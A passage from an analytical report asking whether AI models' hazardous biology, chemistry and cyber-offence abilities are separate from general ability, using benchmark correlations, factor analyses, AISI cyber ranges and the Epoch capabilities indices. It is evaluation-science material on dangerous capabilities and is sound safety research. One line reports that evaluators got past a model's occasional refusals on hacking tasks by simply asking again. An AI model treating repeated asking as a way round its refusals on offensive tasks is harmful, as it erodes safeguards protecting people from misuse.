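These are high correlations. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams that test much the same thing. The 12 general benchmarks correlated with the capabilities score at an average of 0.83, ranging from 0.615 (for the MATH problems) to 0.897 (for MedQA). Each of them helped to define the score, which gave them an advantage over WMDP, but WMDP biology still correlated with it more strongly than MMLU did, at 0.832. On this evidence, hazardous biology was no more separate from general ability than ordinary exam subjects were.

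A correlation of 0.875 means that general ability accounts for roughly 77% (0.875²) of the differences in how models rank on WMDP biology. The other 23% includes errors in measuring general ability, quirks of the test and any separate biology skill. A single biology test isn't enough to tell how much each contributes.

Ren and colleagues correlated each part of WMDP with the capabilities score but not the parts with each other. Correlating WMDP biology with WMDP chemistry would be more informative. If general ability were their only link, the two should correlate at about 0.71, the product of their correlations with the capabilities score (0.875 and 0.811). If they correlated at 0.85 instead, a correlation of about 0.50 would remain after controlling for general ability, which would suggest that they share some hazard-related knowledge.

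The choice of models also makes a strong general factor more likely, because they range from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.875 runs from about 0.74 to 0.94. It is also too small for the slightly higher correlation with compute to show that compute predicts biology knowledge better than general ability does.

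Refusals probably had little effect on these results. For most tests, Ren and colleagues used software that usually compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, so the model cannot refuse. They also measured how often direct requests for harmful help with biology and chemistry failed. Among chat models, this failure rate was almost unrelated to the capabilities score (a correlation of −0.09). Among base models, which have had little or no training to refuse, requests failed less often when the model was more capable (−0.58). Knowledge therefore followed general ability in both groups, but whether a model helped with harmful requests depended largely on what developers did after the first stage of training.

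All of these correlations depend on the models and benchmarks used to calculate them. Ren and colleagues don't claim that the correlations will persist among more capable models, and they recommend measuring them again as developers adopt new training methods.

### WMDP in a four-ability index

A September 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index provides newer data. It uses multidimensional item response theory with four abilities, and no benchmark can have a negative weight on any of them. The analysis also includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers.

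The researchers named each of the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely. "Fluid intelligence" covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. "Agentic capabilities" covers long tasks, including programming. "Legacy QA" consists mainly of older question-answering tests. "Scientific knowledge and reasoning" is defined by WMDP biology, WMDP chemistry, the science questions in GPQA, and FrontierMath. The index therefore groups hazardous biology and chemistry with ordinary science and research-level mathematics, rather than treating them as a separate ability.

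This agrees with the 2024 result and extends it to much newer models, but it is weaker evidence against a separate biology skill than it may seem. The researchers fixed the number of abilities at four, so a narrower ability could appear only by replacing one of them. The index also has no separate general factor. Each ability mixes general ability with something more specific, like the factors in an oblique rotation, and a small biology factor could exist undetected.

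The data are also sparse, with about six scores per test-taker filling only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks. With so many gaps, different sets of abilities explained the scores about equally well, and repeated runs of the analysis converged on two different solutions.

The researchers resolved this with priors, which are assumptions that a Bayesian analysis combines with the data. They constrained the analysis so that experts were at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. They also assumed that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before it. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities. When the analysis used only three abilities, the runs gave different results even with both assumptions.

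Even with four abilities, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. The differences were mostly in agentic capabilities, and the human groups' positions on the science ability barely changed, so they matter little for WMDP.

Including people may have changed the number of dimensions. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and barely better than guessing on GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so a single ability can't explain both. The four-ability index predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version, but part of that improvement may come from differences between people and models rather than among models.

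The human scores also raise doubts about what the science ability is. Every model since 2023 ranks above all the human groups on it, including committees of experts, even though the earliest of these models were not better scientists than the experts. These benchmarks reward breadth, and a model can recall facts from every branch of chemistry and biology, whereas a human expert knows mostly one.

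### Hazardous questions and ordinary science questions

If hazardous knowledge is separate from general science knowledge, the drop in score from general to hazardous questions should vary between models. *FUSE* provides data to check this. It contains 3,773 four-choice questions, about half on biology and half on chemistry, which Jin and colleagues took from two science benchmarks and Chinese university entrance exams. They tested 12 commercial models released between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 304 questions as specific to hazards, including 138 specific enough to help someone cause harm. The rest cover the science a person would need to learn first.

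The knowledge scale in *FUSE* comes from item response theory:

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

θ and b are again ability and difficulty, and 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. The formula has no slope parameter, because 12 models provide far too little data to estimate 3,773 slopes.

On average, models scored 3.8 percentage points lower on the hazard-specific questions than on the whole question bank, and 9.7 points lower on the 138 enabling questions. Jin and colleagues conclude that models' general scientific proficiency overstates their operational knowledge of hazards.

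Most of the smaller gap has a simpler explanation. Of the 304 hazard-specific questions, 265 are about chemistry, and most models score lower in chemistry than in biology whether or not the questions are hazardous. The "same mix" column below shows what each model's ordinary biology and chemistry scores would give on a test with the same proportions of the two subjects as the hazard-specific set:

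| Model | Whole bank | Same mix of subjects | Hazard-specific | Enabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 71.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 82.2% | 78.7% | 75.7% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6% | 75.6% | 79.3% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 78.6% | 73.7% | 65.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.6% | 46.9% | 53.6% | 50.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 75.7% | 72.2% | 71.9% | 66.0% |

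This adjustment shrinks the average gap for hazard-specific questions from 3.8 points to 0.3, so on average the models knew about as much hazardous science as one would expect from their ordinary biology and chemistry scores.

The mix of subjects can't explain all of the gap for the enabling questions. The models averaged 71.1% on chemistry overall, so even if every enabling question were about chemistry, a 5-point gap would remain. The enabling questions are evidently harder, but that alone doesn't indicate a second skill. In the *FUSE* formula, making a question one unit harder can cut a model's chance of answering correctly from 80% to 62%.

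The claim by Jin and colleagues is therefore correct as a warning about interpreting scores. Someone who assumed that a model scoring 80% on general science would also answer 80% of enabling questions correctly would usually overestimate the danger. But evidence of a separate skill would have to come from some models' scores falling much more than others', not from the lower average.

The models' losses differ, but not by much more than chance would produce. On the enabling questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 1.3 points and Kimi K3 lost 14.8. The standard deviation of the 12 losses is about 4.5 points, and with only 138 questions, sampling error alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 4. The models' ranking also changes little. Scores on the whole bank have a rank correlation of 0.93 with scores on the hazard-specific questions and 0.83 with scores on the enabling questions.

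Biology and chemistry differ from each other more clearly. Across the 12 models, scores in the two subjects correlate at 0.80, or 0.73 without GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did especially badly in chemistry. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than the later Claude Opus 4.8 in biology (84.7% to 78.4%) but lower in chemistry (71.2% to 78.6%). With more than 1,800 questions in each subject, differences of 6 or 7 points are too large to be sampling error.

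A second dimension of skill could explain this, but so could a filter that blocks replies. Jin and colleagues count an empty reply to a knowledge question as a wrong answer. Elsewhere in their study, three Claude Opus models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of exchanges, apparently because a system outside the model removed their replies. If the filter also blocked some of the biology questions, Claude Opus 4.8 would look worse at biology than it is. Repeating the test without the filter, or counting empty replies separately, would show which explanation is right.

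*FUSE* also measures how firmly each product declines harmful requests and how usable its answers are when it does answer. Knowledge correlated with firmness at 0.56 and with usability at 0.47, and firmness correlated with usability at 0.33. These modest correlations are weak evidence of three separate skills, because declining a request depends on training and filtering rather than ability. The estimates are also very uncertain because only 12 models were tested, and the 95% interval around 0.47 runs from −0.22 to 0.85. Jin and colleagues describe the three measures as non-redundant, which is a weaker claim than independence.

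### A reversal among open models

Beam ranked much higher on hazardous biology than on ordinary biology, which shouldn't happen if both depend on a single ability. Reflection AI ranked it eighth of 13 open models on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 48.5% compared with 59.3% for the best model, Kimi K3. But Beam came first on the human-pathogen test.

The change in rank exaggerates the difference in performance because most of the models above Beam on the first test had similar scores. Five of the seven scored between 51.8% and 52.3%, so about 4 more points would have put Beam third. But Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max were more than 10 points ahead, which is harder to attribute to chance with 200 questions and three attempts at each.

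Refusals are a more serious problem because both tests score them as wrong answers, and Reflection AI doesn't report them separately for either test. If the other models refused more of the pathogen questions than Beam did, Beam could have come first without knowing more. Reflection AI reports accuracy with refusals excluded for a different test, World-Class Biology. Doing the same for the pathogen test would be a simple way to check this.

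The training data could also matter. Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal information and sexual content from Beam's data, and it describes filters for specific harms as future work. A rival model whose developers had removed texts about dangerous pathogens might do well in molecular biology but badly on the pathogen test. That would be a real difference in knowledge, and it would show that developers can separate knowledge of hazardous biology from other biological knowledge. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this happened.

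### From written answers to laboratory work

Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that a model can help someone carry out an experiment. Reflection AI notes that the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, for example, doesn't measure whether a model improves a person's laboratory work. Someone growing cells has to notice problems, describe them accurately and have enough manual skill to follow advice.

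In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that measured this more directly. They assigned 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole series, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. A 6-point improvement would nearly double the internet group's success rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

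The result is still a reason not to treat written scores as a measure of practical danger. Models can outscore experts on troubleshooting questions without making a clear difference to whether beginners finish the work. The written tests may mostly measure recall, while guiding a beginner is a partly different skill. Or the models may have given good advice that the beginners lacked the manual skill to use. Newer models may also help more than those of mid-2025 did.

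Factor analysis can't settle whether practical laboratory skill is part of general ability, because it needs scores from many models on the same task. Researchers can give thousands of written questions to dozens of models in a day, but a laboratory trial needs many people to test even a few models. The analysis therefore leaves out practical skill, and the correlations between biology tests and general ability describe only performance on written questions.

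### Biological design models

Some AI models learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences, much as a language model learns from text. Scientists use them to predict what a sequence does or to propose new sequences. These models have no general language ability, so they can't answer written questions, even about viruses.

*ViroBench* (2026) tested 66 models trained on DNA and RNA sequences on tasks including classifying and generating viral sequences. The variety of organisms in the training data mattered more than the number of parameters. The researchers used this finding to build a small model that performed 67.5% better than much larger ones. Among the chat models in the "Safetywashing" study, by contrast, training compute and biology scores had a correlation of 0.911. A rule that covers only large models could therefore miss a capable small sequence model.

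Adding these models to a factor analysis would change the result greatly. Suppose an analyst gives a language test and a sequence test to 100 language models and 20 design models. The language models average 60% on the language test and score zero on the sequence test, while the design models do the reverse. Within each group, scores on the group's own test have a standard deviation of 15 points. Across all 120 models, the two tests correlate at about −0.82. With only one design model instead of 20, the correlation would be about −0.37.

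With more tests of each kind, the first component would mostly separate language models from design models. No general factor would appear, even if general ability explained almost all the differences among the language models.

The analyst could instead leave the impossible tests blank. But then no model would have scores on both kinds of test, so the analyst couldn't tell from the data how the two skills are related. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same limitation because it also relies on overlapping scores. It would be better to analyse the two groups of models separately and keep a separate set of tests for design models.

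Design models show that a narrow biological skill can exist without general ability, but they don't show that language models have a separate biology skill. A language model that can write and run programs could also operate a design model for a user. The combined system's skill would then depend partly on general ability and partly on the specialised design model, which no general index covers.

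## Cyber-offence tests compared with general ability

Models with more general ability are usually better at hacking. In April 2026, however, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored above the earlier trend on cyber tests. They were probably further above trend on those tests than in general ability, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty.

### What the tests contain

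In a capture-the-flag challenge, the designers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to retrieve it. Cybench contains 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions, in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). The time the first human team took to solve each challenge in competition gives a rough measure of its difficulty.

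Other tests give the model a description of a known flaw in real software and require it to write an exploit, an input or program that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. In CyberGym, which has 1,507 past flaws, the exploit only has to crash the program. Full marks in ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, and ExploitBench, which has 41, require an exploit that lets the attacker run any code.

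A cyber range is a simulated network of several computers, in which a model must find and carry out a long series of steps without help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built two. "The Last Ones" imitates an attack on a company's network and has 32 steps across about 20 machines. "Cooling Tower" imitates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps.

Multiple-choice quizzes, such as the cybersecurity part of WMDP, measure only what a model knows about hacking.

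### Whether cyber is one skill

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and models may not improve at both equally fast. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes from public evidence that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advance in finding them is harder to judge.

Benchmarks for finding flaws in source code can no longer distinguish the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April, when Anthropic announced that partner companies were using Mythos Preview to check their software, and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the June count at about 1,500, more than three and a half times the highest monthly count before Mythos.

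Greater spending, as well as a better model, may explain this rise. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. The security company AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview then found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms.

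Discovering software flaws and exploiting them also support each other. A model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raises few false alarms. But if exploitation jumped while discovery improved gradually, an analysis with several tests of each might find two cyber factors. Most existing benchmarks measure exploitation, so they can't test whether the two skills form separate factors.

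*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) finds that models working without tools do well in cryptography and forensics but worse at exploiting compiled programs. An agent harness, which is software that lets a model run commands and react to the results, raises scores in every category, most of all in web security. The paper also finds that adding a harness makes more difference than moving to the next generation of models, so a cyber score partly reflects the software around the model.

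*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on realistic challenges and gave credit for partial progress. The best model completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. Agents did best on common types of challenge and worst on those that needed an unusual discovery or a long series of adjustments. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a similar pattern in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Models often chose correct commands but struggled to keep track of a large network or change plan after a dead end.

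None of this shows that cyber-offence involves several separate skills. Long challenges may simply be harder, and the planning over many steps that they require is also necessary for office work and programming. To show separate skills, researchers would need to find that one model is reliably better at one kind of cyber challenge while another model is reliably better at a different kind.

### The Cyber-ECI

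In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, using a modified version of the method behind its other single-domain indices. The benchmarks include Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's capture-the-flag suites and ranges, and tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. Only one is explicitly about defence. Most measure how well a model builds exploits, so the index mainly measures that skill.

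Epoch AI adjusted some tests because even a perfect model couldn't score 100% on them. About 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so Epoch AI set that test's maximum at 95%. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run arbitrary code, so Epoch AI set its maximum at 65%. Any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The Mythos Preview result is for the April version. An earlier version scored close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some observers had thought the two models were equally good at hacking.

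Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from large gains on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, a set of flawed programs for handling cryptocurrency. ExploitGym and ExploitBench are newer tests that the best models haven't saturated. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the top score on Cybench and CyberGym, so even a much better model could gain little there. The results on the newer tests may therefore reflect a real lead that saturated tests would hide. But the size of the lead depends on a few tests, nearly all of which measure exploitation or long attacks.

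The index also combines results that organisations obtained in different ways. AISI's tests count success in a single attempt, while OpenAI counts one of its internal ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. This matters little if everyone scores a given test by the same rule, because the formula gives each test its own difficulty. But companies usually run their internal tests only on their own models, so the comparison between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's relies mainly on a smaller number of shared tests.

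### The same models on the general index

If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were as far ahead of trend in general ability as they are on cyber tests, their cyber results would need no separate explanation. A larger lead on cyber tests would suggest that part of their cyber ability is domain-specific.

Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a general ECI of 158.7, with a 90% interval of 156.4 to 161.5. A straight line through the successive record-holders from September 2024 to March 2026, excluding OpenAI's separate Pro versions, predicts 158.6 for GPT-5.5's release date. GPT-5.5 was therefore almost exactly on trend in general ability, though its interval runs from about 2 months behind the line to 3 months ahead.

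Epoch AI's general-ability table doesn't list Mythos Preview, but Anthropic calculates a similar index from its own mix of public and internal benchmarks. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend for its earlier models. That trend rose by 13.6 points a year, so the lead equals about 5 months of progress.

| Model | Ahead of trend on cyber tests | Ahead of trend in general ability |
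|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 months (3 to 13) | About 5 months (Anthropic's index) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 months (1 to 5) | 0 months (−2 to 3) |

Mythos Preview's cyber lead could be anywhere from 3 to 13 months, so the 2-month difference between its cyber and general leads is far too small to show that any of the cyber lead is specific to cyber. Most of it could have come from general ability. The two leads are also measured against different trends, because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier models. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was slightly below the trend for all companies. Against that trend, Mythos Preview's general lead would probably be nearer 4 months.

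GPT-5.5 provides slightly clearer, but still borderline, evidence that part of cyber ability is separate from general ability. Its cyber lead exceeds its general lead by about 3 months, with a 90% interval of about 0 to 6 months if the errors in the two estimates are independent. The result also depends on which version of the model we choose. The Pro version scored 161.7 in general ability, about 2 months ahead of a trend that includes earlier Pro versions, and that would account for most of the cyber lead.

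The part of a model's cyber score that general ability doesn't explain may reflect skill at working independently for long stretches rather than skill at security. The hardest cyber tests require such work, which counts for less in a general index that also covers science questions and mathematics. An analyst could separate the two explanations by comparing cyber scores with scores on equally long tasks unrelated to security.

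### How fast cyber ability has grown

AISI's measurements allow a rough comparison. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI doesn't yet know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

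Measured by time horizons, software engineering ability grew about as fast as cyber ability until early 2026. AISI used data from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for programming, and calculated that these had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The similar rates fit the idea that both abilities depend on general progress in reasoning and working as an agent.

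This test can't measure how far ahead the two newest models are. Only six of its tasks would take an expert 8 hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The task lengths are also uncertain, because experts estimated most of them without timing anyone.

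The cyber ranges are harder. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step range, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens per attempt rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run, which had more tokens, completed 22 steps. Increasing the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. So a single model's cyber performance depends heavily on how much computation the tester allows.

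Soon afterwards, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, this difference could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version had done less well, so cyber ability can change noticeably without the release of a new model.

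The rate of full completion can jump suddenly because an attack succeeds only if all 32 steps do, so small improvements at each step compound. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they measure only whether a model can attack a poorly protected network.

### Open models and the frontier

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. If such models were further behind the frontier on cyber tasks than in general ability, that would be another sign that the two abilities can separate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two of them on 70 short tasks and on the ranges.

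GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the four-month-older Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concludes that leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind on cyber, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

Epoch AI's general index puts GLM-5.2 in almost the same place. Its score of 152.0 is between those of Opus 4.5 (150.0) and Opus 4.6 (155.0), implying it was about 6 months behind Anthropic's models. The first model from any company to reach 152 was Gemini 3 Pro, 7 months earlier. The two gaps are measured differently, because AISI looks for the closed model with the most similar cyber results, while Epoch AI's index covers many subjects. But these figures give no sign that GLM-5.2 is better or worse at cyber tasks than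 its general ability would predict.

DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, fits less well. Its general score of 149.2 is close to Opus 4.5's, and the two models performed equally well on the short cyber tasks. But on "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose general score is 146.9. General ability predicted its results on short hacking tasks well but overestimated how it would do in a long attack. AISI can't tell whether models get stuck in a cyber range because they lack a cyber skill or because they can't keep a plan going.

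Refusals had little effect on these results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got round this by asking again.

### The case for general ability

Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US congressional subcommittee that the latest cyber abilities follow long-standing trends and were not an unexpected jump. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. His main evidence is researchers' early 2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models of early 2026 scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%.

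This forecast supports the view that programming ability has grown steadily, but it contains no cyber scores. Programming could have been on trend while cyber was ahead of it, as we would expect if cyber ability were partly separate from general ability. The lead in programming may also be considerable, even though 93% is only 6 points above the forecast, because both scores are near the top of the scale. On the logit scale, the forecast rise from 60% to 87% was 1.5 units in a year. The difference between 87% and 93% is another 0.7 units, or more than 5 months of progress at the same pace. Mythos Preview appeared a few months after the forecast date, so its true lead in programming was smaller than that.

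Meserole also lists cases of AI systems finding flaws in real software, from one flaw in the summer of 2024 to about 20 in the summer of 2025. The cases show that the ability didn't appear suddenly, but they come from different systems with different budgets, so they can't be read as a trend. Epoch AI agrees that models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, so the dispute is mostly about exploiting them.

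Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) more directly supports the view that cyber-offence skill is part of general ability. The lab tested 18 models on Cybench, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 21 configurations in total. The weakest models, such as the smallest versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, solved none of the 40 challenges, while stronger models solved up to 10. The lab concludes that capture-the-flag risk appears only above a critical level of capability.

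The threshold may be partly a product of the test. If even the easiest challenge is too hard for weak models, they will all score zero even as their skill gradually improves. A model that solves none of 40 challenges could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%. In addition, half of the capability score comes from quizzes on security and IT operations, so it isn't a pure measure of general ability.

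Testing one model with and without reasoning is more informative. Qwen3-32B solved 7 of 40 Cybench challenges with reasoning and 2 without, while its scores on two security quizzes, CyberMetric and SecEval, changed by about a point or less. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 33% to 77% with reasoning. Reasoning apparently improved the model's general problem-solving, and with it its hacking, without teaching it anything about security. The effect is uncertain, since the 5 extra challenges could be luck, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only one more with reasoning.

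The sharpest rise in Irregular's private tests also has partly general causes. Leading models scored near zero on its hardest challenges until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that year. Irregular attributes this rise to better reasoning, training data and agent software. The better training data could include more material about security, which would make that cause specific to cyber.

Nearly all the models in these comparisons are general-purpose. Developers can also train small models for security work, and *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that some of these matched most frontier models on tests of threat intelligence.

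### One model's profile across domains

Meta tested Code World Model, an open programming model, and three other open models on cyber and biology. If cyber skill came from programming ability rather than general ability, Code World Model should do relatively well at hacking and poorly at biology. At first glance, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* seems to support this, since the model scored about the same as the others on Cybench and lowest on WMDP biology and chemistry.

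| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench challenges solved (of 40) | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Exploits for compiled programs (of 12) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hack The Box, average steps completed | 41.0% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 41.9% |
| WMDP cyber | 63.6% ± 2.2 | 70.5% ± 2.0 | 69.0% ± 2.1 | 61.4% ± 2.1 |
| WMDP biology | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 86.3% ± 1.9 |
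| WMDP chemistry | 64.6% ± 4.5 | 76.5% ± 4.2 | 65.9% ± 4.6 | 73.3% ± 4.3 |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7% ± 2.7 | 15.9% ± 2.6 | 12.5% ± 2.3 | 25.0% ± 3.1 |

The margins are 95% intervals. For the first two tests, a challenge counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Hack The Box is a training platform for security professionals, and the models tried to break into ten of its practice machines. None of the four models fully succeeded.

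Cybench has too few challenges to show whether Code World Model is somewhat better or worse at hacking than the other models. If we treat the 40 challenges as a sample of possible ones, solving 10 of them implies a true rate between about 14% and 40%, a range that includes all the other models' results. Meta also noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting a challenge, so its score may be too low.

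Code World Model's lower biology score is more certain, because the gap of 5 to 8 points is larger than the margins of error. In chemistry, it was clearly behind two of the models but nearly tied with Qwen3-Coder. But it was also behind two of the others on WMDP's cyber questions and had the lowest average on Hack The Box. It came second on BioLP-Bench, which asks models to find the mistake that would ruin a laboratory procedure.

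The profile therefore looks more like a shortage of factual knowledge than like strength in cyber and weakness in biology. Code World Model has 32 billion parameters, compared with 120 billion for gpt-oss-120b and 480 billion for Qwen3-Coder, and a smaller model can store fewer facts. WMDP consists of factual questions, while Cybench and BioLP-Bench require more problem-solving.

The other models' results also differed between the two kinds of test. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on WMDP's cyber questions but solved the fewest Cybench challenges, while gpt-oss-120b scored lowest on the questions but solved the most challenges. With only four models and such small differences on Cybench, this reversal could be due to chance, but it is a reason to consider quiz and practical test results separately.

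### No factor analysis has settled the question

No published factor analysis appears to combine enough cyber tests with tests from other domains to estimate a cyber group factor. The batteries that Zhu and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analysed were not designed around cyber. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three factors in 134 models' scores on eight safety benchmarks, but those benchmarks measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, not the ability to carry them out.

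Two studies apply item response theory to cyber tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted a model with a single ability to agents' results on 250 security tasks. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted success rates for three tiers of agents were 77%, 61% and 42%. A single-ability model can't reveal a second skill. *SecProbe* (2026) compared a single-ability model with one that also lets each agent have its own strengths in particular programming languages and types of security flaw. This comparison could reveal several skills within cyber, but both studies used only security tasks, so neither provides evidence about general ability.

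The data closest to a suitable battery are in Shanghai AI Lab's report, which gives scores for the same 21 configurations on 11 general tests, three security quizzes and Cybench. The report didn't run a factor analysis, but we can use the lab's own method to build a general index from its published scores, rescaling each general test from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest and averaging the results. The index correlates at 0.83 with Cybench and, among the security quizzes, at 0.84 with SecEval, 0.64 with CyberMetric and 0.59 with SecBench.

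The table compares the observed correlations between security tests with those that general ability alone would produce, and the last column shows what remains after allowing for the index:

| Pair of tests | Observed correlation | Implied by general index | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval and CyberMetric | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| SecEval and SecBench | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| CyberMetric and SecBench | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
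| Cybench and CyberMetric | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Cybench and SecEval | 0.66 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Cybench and SecBench | 0.40 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

The three quizzes have something in common besides general ability, which could be security knowledge or just habits that help with quizzes. The largest remaining correlation, 0.63 between CyberMetric and SecBench, comes mostly from Mistral Small, which did unusually badly on both. Without that model, the correlation falls to 0.09, and the average for the three pairs of quizzes falls from 0.45 to 0.26.

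Cybench shows no such link. Its remaining correlations with the security quizzes average about zero, with or without Mistral Small. In these data, Cybench correlates most strongly with GAIA (0.89), a test of everyday assistant work such as searching the web and handling files. It correlates at 0.73 with AIME 2024 and at only 0.40 to 0.66 with the quizzes, which test knowledge of security.

Cybench and GAIA scores may be correlated partly because Shanghai AI Lab ran both tests with the same kind of agent software, so a model that handled the software badly would have done poorly on both. With only 21 configurations, a remaining correlation near zero has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.4, so a moderate shared cyber skill could have gone unnoticed. The data come from models available by July 2025, none of which solved more than a quarter of the Cybench challenges.

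Epoch AI's collection contains enough practical cyber tests for a similar analysis of newer models, but many scores are missing because several tests are private and developers mostly report results for their own models.

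## Whether scale predicts dangerous capabilities

If hacking depends mostly on general ability, a forecast of how capable the next model will be should also predict how well it hacks. In early 2025, researchers made such a forecast for Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The leading models scored more than 10 percentage points above the forecast, while their programming scores fell slightly short of a forecast made by the same method.

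Forecasters can base predictions of dangerous capabilities on training compute, release date or a general capability score. Developers can plan training compute and the closely related model size before training begins, but they often keep the figures secret. Release dates are public and stand in for everything that improves with time, including compute, data and methods. A general capability score, such as the ECI or the first principal component of several benchmarks, is the closest of the three to ability itself, but nobody can calculate it until the model exists, so forecasters must first predict the score for future models.

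### The two-step forecast

An ordinary scaling law comes from training one family of models at several sizes and extending the trend. This is expensive, and the result applies only to that family. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed using the many models that already exist. In its simplest form, their method has two equations:

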